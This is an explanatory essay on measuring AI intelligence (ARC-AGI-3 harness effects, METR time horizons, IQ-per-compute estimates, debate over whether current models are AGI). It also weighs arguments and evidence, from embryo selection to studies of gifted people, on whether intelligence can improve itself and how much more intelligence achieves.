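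In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and determines what it can keep from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI built for its own models.

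| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model tested with the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

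The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but there is a good case for using the adapter to compare a model with people, because a person playing a game remembers why they made their last move. Someone who forgot all their thoughts between moves and had only a few notes to go on would probably do much worse.

ARC Prize also compared how many actions people and Astra needed. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Leaving out people who did not finish probably makes this baseline harder to beat. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

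This result counts against the view that AI needs far more experience than people to learn a new task. But counting actions leaves out what Astra already knew from its training, so it does not fully measure learning efficiency as Chollet defines it. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

### Time horizons

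METR measures AI against people in hours of work. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have a model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed more often on tasks that take people less time, so the researchers fit a curve:

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is one hour and its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. The model may finish a one-hour task in a few minutes, since task length is measured by how long a person takes.

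METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By then Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and in May METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Time horizons have two advantages over IQ. Hours form a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say a horizon has doubled. A horizon can also keep growing after a model outperforms every person on a particular test, as long as someone can do longer tasks and researchers can time them.

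That second condition has become hard to meet. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a test had only five tasks longer than that, one more success would raise the model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points. Timing people on month-long tasks would also take months and be expensive.

A doubled horizon does not mean doubled intelligence, either. Some tasks take a person all day because they are difficult, and others because they involve a lot of routine work that a machine can do quickly. The tasks also need clear instructions and a result that researchers can score, which much research lacks. A 50% success rate is also low for work with many steps. A project that needs ten such tasks to succeed in a row, with no chance to correct a failure, would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. At an 80% success rate per task, it would succeed about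 11% of the time.

### IQ points per unit of compute

In August 2026, a writer on an online forum tried to connect IQ with effective compute (training computation adjusted for efficiency). He estimated that a tenfold increase is worth roughly 50 IQ points, in three steps:

1. Typical benchmarks go from about 10% to 90% solved in roughly a year. Effective compute grows about tenfold in a year, so this takes about one tenfold increase.
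2. Among people, the chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly goes from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points.
3. If the two rises represent the same change in ability, a tenfold increase in effective compute equals 50 IQ points.

Step 2 uses the same kind of curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the chance of answering a question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over 50 IQ points, someone with a 50% chance would have a 79% chance if their IQ were 15 points higher.

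Both widths vary a lot. The writer gives 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude for benchmarks and 25 to 70 points or more for IQ questions. Dividing the IQ width by the benchmark width gives 12.5 to 140 points per order of magnitude at the extremes, though his own range is 25 to 100.

More direct evidence suggests a lower figure. The best offline scores on TrackingAI rose by 15 to 20 points a year between early 2024 and mid-2026, while effective compute grew about tenfold a year. Redwood Research estimated one standard deviation, or 15 points, based partly on exams. The forum writer regards the TrackingAI figure as a lower bound. He argues that models' gains on a whole test are spread over a longer period than their gains on any one question, because some questions that are easy for humans are hard for models, and vice versa.

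Prices allow another rough check on the figure of 50 points per tenfold increase in training compute. Claude Opus 5 scored 130 on TrackingAI's offline test, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 scored 113. Opus's price is about 2.5 times Sonnet's. If price is proportional to model size, and training compute to the square of size, Opus had about 6 times the training compute. The gap should then be about 40 points, but it was 17. This is weak evidence, because companies often train smaller models to imitate larger ones, which makes them better than their size would suggest.

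The estimate also depends on step 3, for which there is no direct evidence. Benchmarks mix easy and hard questions by design, so the average score rises more slowly than the success rate on a single question. Correcting for this would make each tenfold increase worth more than 50 points. As one reader objected, designers also choose benchmarks that current models fail but later ones may solve, so the time scores take to rise from 10% to 90% partly reflects those choices.

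Applied to people, the conversion would imply a 63-fold difference in effective compute between an IQ of 55 and one of 145, though brains differ far less than that in size and energy use. The writer suggests that some brains may use their neurons much more efficiently, or that only a small and variable part of the brain does the kind of thinking that IQ tests measure. It could also be that differences between people have little in common with differences between models.

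In a better test, researchers would give the same unpublished questions to many people and to many models with known training compute, then compare the two curves question by question. The writer found no study that had done this.

He also extends the conversion far beyond the human range, and calculates that going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases in effective compute. With his own range of 25 to 100 points per tenfold increase, it could take from 9 to 36. An IQ of 1,000 has no meaning as a rank among people. It could only be meaningful as a prediction of which questions a machine would solve, and nobody has questions that difficult with known IQ values.

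### Whether current models have human-level intelligence

In February 2026, *Nature* published a commentary by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They argued that AI systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises the commentary and prints replies from other philosophers.

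Chen and his co-authors start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but argue that people can still recognise clear cases. People judge each other's intelligence by what others do and say, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and his co-authors argue that machines should be judged the same way. Current models perform at an expert level in many fields, which is more than anyone demands of a single person.

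They also answer several objections to calling models intelligent. They argue that inventing facts doesn't rule out intelligence, since people have false memories. Nor does acting only when given a task, since an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. And a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took one, so needing far more data than children do doesn't make models less intelligent.

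The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. A large enough table of stored answers could produce the right output for every input, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person gives a good answer, we have reason to think they reached it in much the way we would. We know that a language model came about very differently, so the same answer from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence. Maudlin does not regard this as bias against machines, because a good inference uses all the available information.

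Daniel Story finds the commentary inconsistent because it defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but calls requiring tasks that involve a body "anthropocentric bias". Will Conner thinks general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and finds the remark about oracles too brief to address this. Elisa Freschi rejects the chess comparison. A child learns a language from a tiny fraction of the text a model needs, which she thinks shows that the child recognises patterns in a way the model does not.

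Much of this disagreement comes from using different definitions of intelligence. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, only results count, so the chess reply succeeds and even Maudlin's table would be intelligent. Under Chollet's definition, Freschi is right that the amount of data matters. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, seven months after the commentary, strengthens the case that models can learn some new tasks efficiently after training, but it doesn't change how much data the training used.

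By the ten-ability test, the models of 2025 are not AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* explains that this definition requires AI to match humans in every ability, so GPT-5's weak abilities rule it out, however strong the others are. Chen and his co-authors do not require this, since a person can also lack an ability and still be generally intelligent. GPT-5 could therefore be generally intelligent by their standard and only 57% of the way to AGI by the ten-ability test. An August 2026 copy of Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it does not show whether newer models meet the definition.

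Neither answer determines whether AI can improve itself. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" separately from AGI, as AI that can carry out all of AI research and development and create markedly better systems without human input. They say it could arrive before or after AGI. A model could be an excellent AI researcher and still fail the tests of hearing and musical judgment. Matching a well-educated adult in every ability might not make it one, since most well-educated adults cannot do AI research.

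## Whether intelligence can be used to raise intelligence

An AI system that improved AI would be using intelligence to make more intelligence. People are intelligent too, yet they have not found a way to make each other much cleverer, and some sceptics conclude that machines will not find one either. Their argument has four steps:

1. If making a mind cleverer were a problem that intelligence could solve, clever people would already be raising other people's IQs.
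2. They are not doing so.
3. Making a mind cleverer is therefore not a problem that intelligence can solve.
4. So we should not expect a clever machine to make itself cleverer.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang doubted in The New Yorker in 2021 that someone with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350, according to cowtrix's reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*.

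Step 2 is false as stated. Longer schooling, iodised salt and lower exposure to lead have all raised IQs, and people had to work out that they would. But these measures mostly repair deficits, so a sceptic can narrow step 2 to the true claim that clever people have not found a way to lift others far above the normal range.

Step 1 is harder to defend, because people may have failed for lack of knowledge or tools. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines showing someone in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. However clever they were, they would not see that it could cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure.

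How much people's failure to make each other much cleverer counts as evidence depends on how likely they were to succeed. Suppose we start with a 50% estimate that intelligence is good at improving minds of every kind. If that would have given people an 80% chance of succeeding by now, their failure should lower our estimate to 17%. If it would have given them only a 10% chance, because brains are so hard to work on, their failure should lower it only to 47%.

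Cowtrix also objects to the size of Chiang's step. A teacher with an IQ of 300 might struggle to produce a student with an IQ of 350, but a student with an IQ of 301 is easier to imagine, and 50 such steps cover the same distance. IQs that high have no meaning as ranks, but the point applies to any scale of ability. The argument depends on the steps not getting much harder. If each step takes 10% longer than the one before, all 50 take about 1,160 times as long as the first, compared with about 10 times as long if each takes 10% less time.

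### What software allows and brains do not

To improve something by experiment, researchers change it, check whether the change helped, and repeat what worked. All of this is difficult with brains.

Researchers cannot redesign a healthy adult's brain, or raise the same child twice to measure the effect of a school. An experiment that starts at birth and ends with an adult IQ test takes about 20 years, so researchers could run only five in sequence in a century. If training an experimental AI model takes a week, developers could train more than 5,000 in sequence in the same time. Developers can also discard a thousand failed models, but researchers may not risk harming a thousand children to test whether a treatment raises IQ.

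Small gains are also hard to detect in people. According to the critical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a person's scores on two IQ tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average. Researchers would need about 3,500 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain. Cowtrix's small steps would therefore be slow and expensive to find in people. AI developers, by contrast, can train two models that differ in one respect, give both the same thousands of questions, and train them again from a different random start.

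Once a change works, developers can use it in every later model and copy the finished model onto as many computers as they can afford. Each generation of people has to learn everything again. Chollet pointed out that scientists need more training as knowledge grows, and MIRI, in its reply, treats this as a limitation of brains that machines need not share.

Developers can enlarge a model as well. Cowtrix calls computing power the main "intelligence knob" and notes that nobody can attach a second brain to their own. On this view, developers don't need to understand how a network works to make a better one, because more computation has repeatedly produced better networks.

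Developers can change any number inside a neural network, but they rarely know which changes would make it more capable, so they mostly train a new one. The largest training runs cost too much to repeat often, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

Machines can also become faster without becoming able to solve harder problems. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) predicts that ten years after the first human-level AI, computers of the same price will run it 1,000 times as fast as a person thinks. It could then take a college course, including the homework, in ten minutes. But Hall distinguishes speed from the limit of what a mind can learn, and observes that chimpanzees will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, no matter how long they work.

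These differences make the human failure much less surprising, so it is weak evidence about machines. They do not show that machines would succeed.

### Why evolution may have left few easy gains

There may be few easy ways to raise human intelligence because natural selection has already found most of them. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn this idea into a test for any proposed enhancement, meaning a change that takes an ability beyond its normal healthy state or adds a new one. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" is to explain why, if the change would be an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. They describe three kinds of good answer.

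Conditions may have changed since the human brain evolved. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. A brain that needed even more would have been dangerous for hunter-gatherers, who were often short of food. The mother's birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head. Many people now have plenty to eat, and surgeons can deliver a baby by caesarean section. A treatment that made the brain grow slightly more before birth might therefore help today, even though it would once have been harmful. Bostrom and Sandberg offer this treatment as a hypothetical example.

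People may also want traits that natural selection does not favour. Selection favours genes that leave more descendants, but someone might want to be better at mathematics even if it didn't affect how many children they had.

Finally, natural selection may have been unable to produce some designs. MIRI's reply gives the examples of steel bones and wheels. Engineers build with steel and wheels, but no animal has evolved either, because a series of small changes doesn't easily lead to them.

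The challenge helps to explain why repairing deficits has worked better than enhancement. Removing lead lets a child's brain develop as it normally would, so it is easy to explain why evolution had not already produced the improvement. That would be harder to explain for a drug that raised a healthy person's IQ. Bostrom and Sandberg are cautious even about caffeine and the stimulant modafinil, which let people stay awake longer, because sleep does more than save energy and someone who sleeps less may lose its other benefits.

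Sexual reproduction also limits how far one person's brain can differ from another's. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about 1 person in 1,000 would have all ten, and most of that person's children would not inherit the full set, so selection would hardly favour any of the genes for their role in the ability. Yudkowsky concludes that complex mental machinery has to be nearly universal in a species, and that even Einstein's brain had the same basic design as everyone else's. A machine's designers don't face this limit, because they can add ten new parts at once.

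Chollet suspected that brains might already be close to a limit. He argued that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them, and suggested that very high IQs might go with some mental illnesses for a similar reason. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky asks why the same argument would not have prevented people from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. He also cites the growth of our ancestors' brains over the last few million years. Natural selection favors a larger brain only while the advantages of extra tissue outweigh its disadvantages, such as the energy it uses, so he infers that the advantages must have been increasing. But brains could also have grown because food became easier to get, which would have made the extra energy use less of a disadvantage.

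A similar challenge applies to AI, although natural selection did not tune it directly. Thousands of developers have been looking for improvements for years, so if a new idea would make models much better, why is nobody using it already? Often there is a good answer, such as a faster chip that has just become available.

### Embryo selection

The most developed proposal for raising IQ by design is to choose between embryos. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. The parents can then have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

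*Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated how much selecting embryos could raise IQ. The gain depends on how much embryos from the same parents differ. IQ has a variance of 225, so if genes account for half of it, the genetic variance is 112.5. Roughly half of that, or 56.25, is variation between siblings. Its square root gives a standard deviation of 7.5 points, the figure the paper used.

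The rest of the calculation uses order statistics, the mathematics of the highest and lowest values in a sample. The highest of ten random values from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best of ten embryos would therefore add 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, compared with choosing at random. The same method gives the other figures here:

| Embryos to choose from | Average gain with perfect genetic prediction | Average gain if the score explains 10% of the variance in IQ |
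|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 10.9 |

The gains from selecting among more embryos diminish quickly. With perfect prediction, going from 10 embryos to 100 adds 7 IQ points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 5 to 6.

Later estimates are much lower than 11.5 points. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, calculated that selecting the best of ten embryos could add at most about 9 points if the genetic score captured all the effects of common variants, and about 3 with the best score available in 2016. A typical IVF cycle produces about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. After allowing for such losses, Gwern estimated an average gain of 0.39 points in one group of patients and 0.68 in another.

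Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) expected the top-scoring embryo to be about 2.5 IQ points above the average, and stressed that the resulting adult's IQ could differ greatly from the prediction. The critical essay on embryo selection estimates that choosing among ten embryos would gain 6 points, which is less than the average difference between two test results from the same person.

Scores also work less well for choosing between siblings than for comparing strangers, partly because siblings share a home. Turley (2021) adds that researchers developed the scores from people of European ancestry, while many customers have other ancestries, and that the children will grow up in different conditions from the people studied. Scores for disease have the same weakness. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a 2026 study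 of breast-cancer scores, does not support using such screening on its own in everyday care.

Companies already sell embryo selection with IQ predictions. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of the company Herasight, discusses why most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Parents may also care about the risk of disease. Gwern dates the first baby born after selection for several traits to 2020, so nobody could yet have measured the effect on adult IQ.

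A more radical version, iterated embryo selection, would repeat the process in the laboratory. As EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes it, scientists would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again. This could fit several generations of selection into much less time than a child takes to grow up, and in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations. The technique depends on methods of making human eggs and sperm from stem cells that do not yet exist. Gwern notes that it could only combine variants the original donors carried.

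Embryo selection shows that raising intelligence might not require understanding it. The scores used to rank embryos rely on correlations between genetic variants and test results, so a laboratory can use them without knowing what most of the variants do in the brain. Farmers similarly bred better cattle before anyone knew about DNA.

Even so, it would be a very slow kind of self-improvement. The selected children would have to grow up and become geneticists before they could use their higher IQs to improve the method, so each round would take about 30 years. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. Iterated selection would be faster, but the same scientists would carry out every round, so its gains would not come from cleverer people doing the work.

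### Progress without cleverer researchers

AI research is the best counterexample to step 3. The people who build AI models have about the same IQs as the people who built them a few years ago, but the models have become much better. METR's time horizons grew from minutes to many hours in about three years. If these gains count as gains in intelligence, ordinary human intelligence can raise the intelligence of a machine.

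A sceptic could answer that people have only raised machines towards their own level. Hall makes the related point that an AI as intelligent as the people who built it should be able to build another just as intelligent, but that neither it nor they could necessarily build something better. In narrow fields, however, people have built machines that surpass them. AlphaGo, for example, beat Go champions whom its programmers could not have beaten.

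The sceptic could also say that intelligence does not explain the progress. If researchers' IQs have stayed the same while their results have improved, something else must have changed, such as the chips, the funding or the field's accumulated knowledge. This seems right, and it leaves a gap in the case for an explosion. To support premise 4, that more intelligence makes further gains easier, we need to know how much faster cleverer researchers would have been, and we cannot learn this from progress made by people of constant intelligence.

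Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* builds on Hall's paper and argues that people confuse IQ, which stays fairly stable over a person's life, with the growing knowledge and sophistication of the scientific community. The average IQ of scientists may have fallen since Galileo's time because there are so many more of them, yet science can do far more now. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a similar distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using aids such as technology.

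### Improvement by civilisations

This distinction gives sceptics a better argument than the failure to raise IQ does. They can accept that intelligence improves itself, but hold that this happens in civilisations rather than in single minds. Chollet makes this case in a 2017 essay. In passages that MIRI quotes, he argues that a person's abilities depend mostly on books, tools, other people and institutions. He thinks no individual could build a superhuman AI, but billions of people adding to each other's work over centuries might. On this view, the AI would be one more contributor to civilisation, and no more able than a single person to build its successor alone.

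Chollet adds that civilisation has been improving itself for a long time without an intelligence explosion. As one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, and he thinks science has advanced at a roughly constant pace as a result.

Hall shared the premise but not the pessimism about growth. Individual people do not improve themselves exponentially. They learn quickly as children, then settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world, and eventually age and die. A scientific community can replace its members and test many rival ideas, including ones that most experts think are wrong. Hall saw no upper limit to what such a community could learn, and thought that science and technology had improved exponentially by feeding back into each other. He concluded that AI could not improve itself without limit until there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.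 Because this would take time, he expected a slower takeoff than others feared.

Companies are a smaller example. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a 2010 passage by Naam about the chipmaker Intel, whose engineers use computers to design faster chips, which then make their computers better at designing the next ones. With its thousands of people and machines, Intel can do things no single person could, yet its growth slowed as it became larger. But sales growth is not a good measure of how fast a company's abilities are growing, since it may slow only because the company has run out of customers.

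Vinding argues that the same thing would happen on a larger scale if machines took over the programming of AI. Even a million times as many programmers would soon have to wait for computer hardware and energy, which depend on the rest of the economy. Whether intelligence can explode is then much the same question as whether the economy can. Vinding accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but sees recent trends as a reason for doubt.

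In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky answers that human groups are a poor guide because people combine their abilities so inefficiently. In a game called Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that one somewhat better brain can beat thousands of others, since people can share their thoughts only through slow speech. An AI could have a much larger and faster mind, with direct access to its own tools. Like Hastings-Woodhouse, he also points to how quickly a machine overtook human players at Go.

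These examples show that a single system can sometimes outdo a large group, but both are board games. A chess team has to agree on one move at a time, so extra players help little. Scientists can divide the work, with one group building an instrument and another using it. Most of their experiments, unlike a game of Go, cannot be run inside a computer. Kasparov's skill also came partly from what he had learned from generations of earlier players.

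Yudkowsky also rejects Chollet's claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially, and cites the world economy as a counterexample. He broadly agrees that science has not sped up in recent decades, but blames this mainly on badly run human institutions. That explanation would be hard to test, and bad management could slow AI companies too.

Machines might also form a civilisation of their own. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) object in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that human intelligence comes from cooperation, while AI systems process information in isolation. This objection applies better to a single chatbot answering a question than to a group of AI agents, which can exchange messages and build on each other's work. In *Until Its Time Comes*, another reply to Chiang, De Vries agrees that improvement happens at the level of civilisation but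 points out that AI already develops inside it, with people and machines finding improvements together.

The collective view therefore does not rule out very rapid progress. Foresight Institute imagines 100,000 human-level minds running 100 times as fast as people. In a year they would do as much thinking as ten million researchers. According to the essay, they would make the same discoveries that people would eventually have made, only sooner. A century of discoveries in a few years would still be an explosion to someone living through it.

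How much sooner depends on how much thinking limits the pace of research. Chollet wrote that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, progress might be 50 times as fast. He guessed that computers 1,000 times as fast would speed it up by at most a factor of 5. If researchers worked as they do now, a 50-fold gain would require thinking to take up about 98% of a project's time, leaving 2% for everything else, such as waiting for experiments to finish. But Yudkowsky expected them to adapt by choosing smaller experiments with quicker results. If waiting took up half the time and they could not shorten it, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace.

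## What differences between people show about the value of more intelligence

A machine could outdo people by thinking better as well as faster. People differ in how well they think, so comparing them gives some evidence about the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a mind achieves for a given increase in its ability.

### The argument from geniuses

Chollet's 2017 essay argues that the returns to more intelligence are weak. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he writes that "exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, confer you with proportionally exceptional power". He argues that if the brain determined how well a person could solve problems, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and would take over the world, but in practice they do neither.

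Chollet thinks a person's surroundings set the limit on what they can achieve. Someone with great potential born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. He compares improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt while the rest of the production line stays the same. He expects that an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a clever person does.

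He has a point about power, which has not always gone to the most intelligent people, but his claim about unsolved problems is weaker. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. But these men are famous for their discoveries, so their examples don't show how many equally able people discovered nothing important. The meaning of "proportionally" exceptional power is also unclear, because IQ ranks people and doesn't measure an amount of intelligence.

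### People as a narrow sample

Yudkowsky's main reply, published by MIRI, is that people are too similar for the argument to work. Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's, or 10,000 times as fast. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same model, with the same engine and slightly different ornaments, and concludes that even the greatest genius shows only what a small improvement on an ordinary brain can do.

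Brain size illustrates how small the differences between people are. Redwood Research puts one standard deviation (SD) of human brain volume at about 12%, and estimates that people whose brains are one SD larger have IQs about 0.3 SDs higher. A brain ten times the average size would be about 20 SDs above average, because 1.12 to the 20th power is roughly 10. If the human trend continued that far, IQ would rise by 6 SDs. Nobody has a brain nearly that large, so we can't check whether the trend would hold.

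A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a person's, which is nearly 10 standard deviations below the human average. Extending the trend between brain size and IQ that far would give the chimpanzee an IQ of about 56. But a person with that score can usually hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can do. The differences between people therefore seem to understate the difference between the two species, probably because human and chimpanzee brains differ in organisation as well as size.

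Yudkowsky's reply rebuts the claim that human geniuses mark the limit of what intelligence can do, but it doesn't show that returns to intelligence are high beyond the human range. He finds it easy to imagine a world where von Neumann was no more impressive than in ours, yet a mind much larger and faster than von Neumann's could achieve a great deal. A sceptic can just as easily imagine a world where such a mind would achieve little more than von Neumann did.

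### The comparison with chimpanzees

Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's argument would not apply to chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but people have walked on the Moon. This one case refutes the general rule that the best member of a species shows how much any mind could achieve.

The comparison with chimpanzees is less useful for predicting how far machines might surpass people. Human brains have changed little in 20,000 years, yet for most of that time nobody could have built a rocket. People reached the Moon by adding to each other's knowledge over hundreds of generations. Chollet says that a clever person who grew up in the jungle would be only a "hairless ape". The gap between people and chimpanzees therefore exists partly because people accumulate far more knowledge. Individual brains still matter, though, since chimpanzees also live in groups and have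 never built a civilisation.

It is also possible that a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans can occur only once. With a pen, paper and enough time, a person can carry out any procedure that a computer can, while a chimpanzee cannot even learn what a procedure is. Some people conclude that humans are already general reasoners, so a machine could be faster and have a better memory but could never solve a problem that people could not solve in principle.

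Much depends on "enough time", though. If a proof would take mathematicians 10,000 years, it is out of their reach in practice, and a machine that found it in a week would have a very large advantage. People also differ in what they can learn. If general reasoning were all or nothing, there should be a level of ability at which people suddenly become able to master quantum physics, but nobody has identified one.

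Human evolution suggests that our intelligence is nowhere near the maximum. Our ancestors took millions of years to evolve brains capable of civilisation, then built one almost immediately by the standards of evolution. The first species to do this was probably only just clever enough, because a much cleverer one would have had to evolve without building a civilisation on the way. This argument doesn't show how much a species would gain from being cleverer than us.

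### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's third example is AlphaGo Zero. Its predecessor, DeepMind's original AlphaGo, learned partly from records of human games of Go. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself, and in three days was far better than any human player. Von Neumann could not have worked out how to play Go well on his own and then beaten the world's champions. Yudkowsky concludes that we cannot in general infer the limits of machine ability from the limits of human ability.

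Redwood Research used DeepMind's training chart for one version of its Go program to estimate how quickly the program passed through the range of the best human players. Between the 15th and 40th hours of training, its Elo rating rose from 2400, roughly that of the 1,000th-best human player, to 4000, somewhat above the best. A player rated 1,600 points higher than an opponent should win about 9,999 games out of 10,000. The computation used in training rose less than threefold in that time, and Redwood Research estimates the gain at about 1.9 standard deviations of human skill. However, comparing two moments in one training run can make progress look faster than it was, and Go programs in general passed through the human range more slowly.

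The example shows that a machine can surpass in days what people have learned about a subject over many generations, though the subject here is a game that a computer can play very fast and that always has a clear winner. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games in its three days, and a person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. By the definition of intelligence that Chollet later proposed, this is better evidence of skill than of intelligence, because the program needed so much practice.

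Yudkowsky sees no sharp distinction between learning Go and learning to reason or do science. The important difference between fields is how quickly a learner can find out whether it was right. A program can check a mathematical proof or code in seconds, so progress in mathematics and programming could resemble progress in Go. But a clinical trial takes months or years, however intelligent its designer is.

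### Achievement among the most able people

Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky relies on systematic data about very able people. The longest-running source of such data is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started in the United States in 1971. Its researchers gave children of 12 and 13 the SAT, a college admissions test that most people take at about 17. Children in the top 1% get nearly everything right on an ordinary school test, but a test for much older pupils can show large differences between them.

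*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) reported on 1,586 of these children more than 25 years later. All had been in the top 1%, yet those with higher mathematics scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults, even among people with the same level of degree. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. By age 38, about 44% had a doctorate, compared with roughly 2% of Americans.

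So even among very able people, those with more ability tend to achieve more. Ability may not be the whole cause, because children who do well on the SAT at 13 often also have educated parents and good schools. Counting how many people have at least one patent also doesn't measure how much each person contributed, which is what a forecast about AI research would need.

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, looked for a level above which higher scores stop helping, using four studies that had followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain from their youth. They found no such level. Most outcomes, such as education, occupation and health, either improved steadily with ability or had almost no relationship with it. But one would expect only about 65 people in a sample of this size to have an IQ above 145, so the study provides little evidence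 about people in that range.

A Swedish study did find a plateau. *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one SD above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

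The two findings can both be true, because they answer different questions. Brown and his co-authors asked how well people of a given ability do, while the Swedish researchers asked how able people with a given wage are. Suppose that there are 1,000 people at each of three IQs:

| IQ | People with a high wage | People with a top wage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 115 | 200 | 20 |
| 130 | 300 | 30 |

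In one example, ability helps people reach a high wage but makes no difference to who then rises to a top wage. The average IQ is therefore 120 in both groups, which makes ability appear to level off, even though someone with an IQ of 130 is three times as likely to reach a top wage as someone with an IQ of 100.

This supports part of Chollet's claim. The very highest positions seem to depend heavily on things other than test scores, such as family background and early luck. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that more ability doesn't help, least of all in science.

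### Top researchers as a unit of measurement

People who forecast AI progress care less about how much wealth and power smarter people gain than about how much more the best researchers discover. A company whose AI systems all got four times as much from each experiment as an ordinary scientist does would make much faster progress, even though a single scientist that good would not take over the world.

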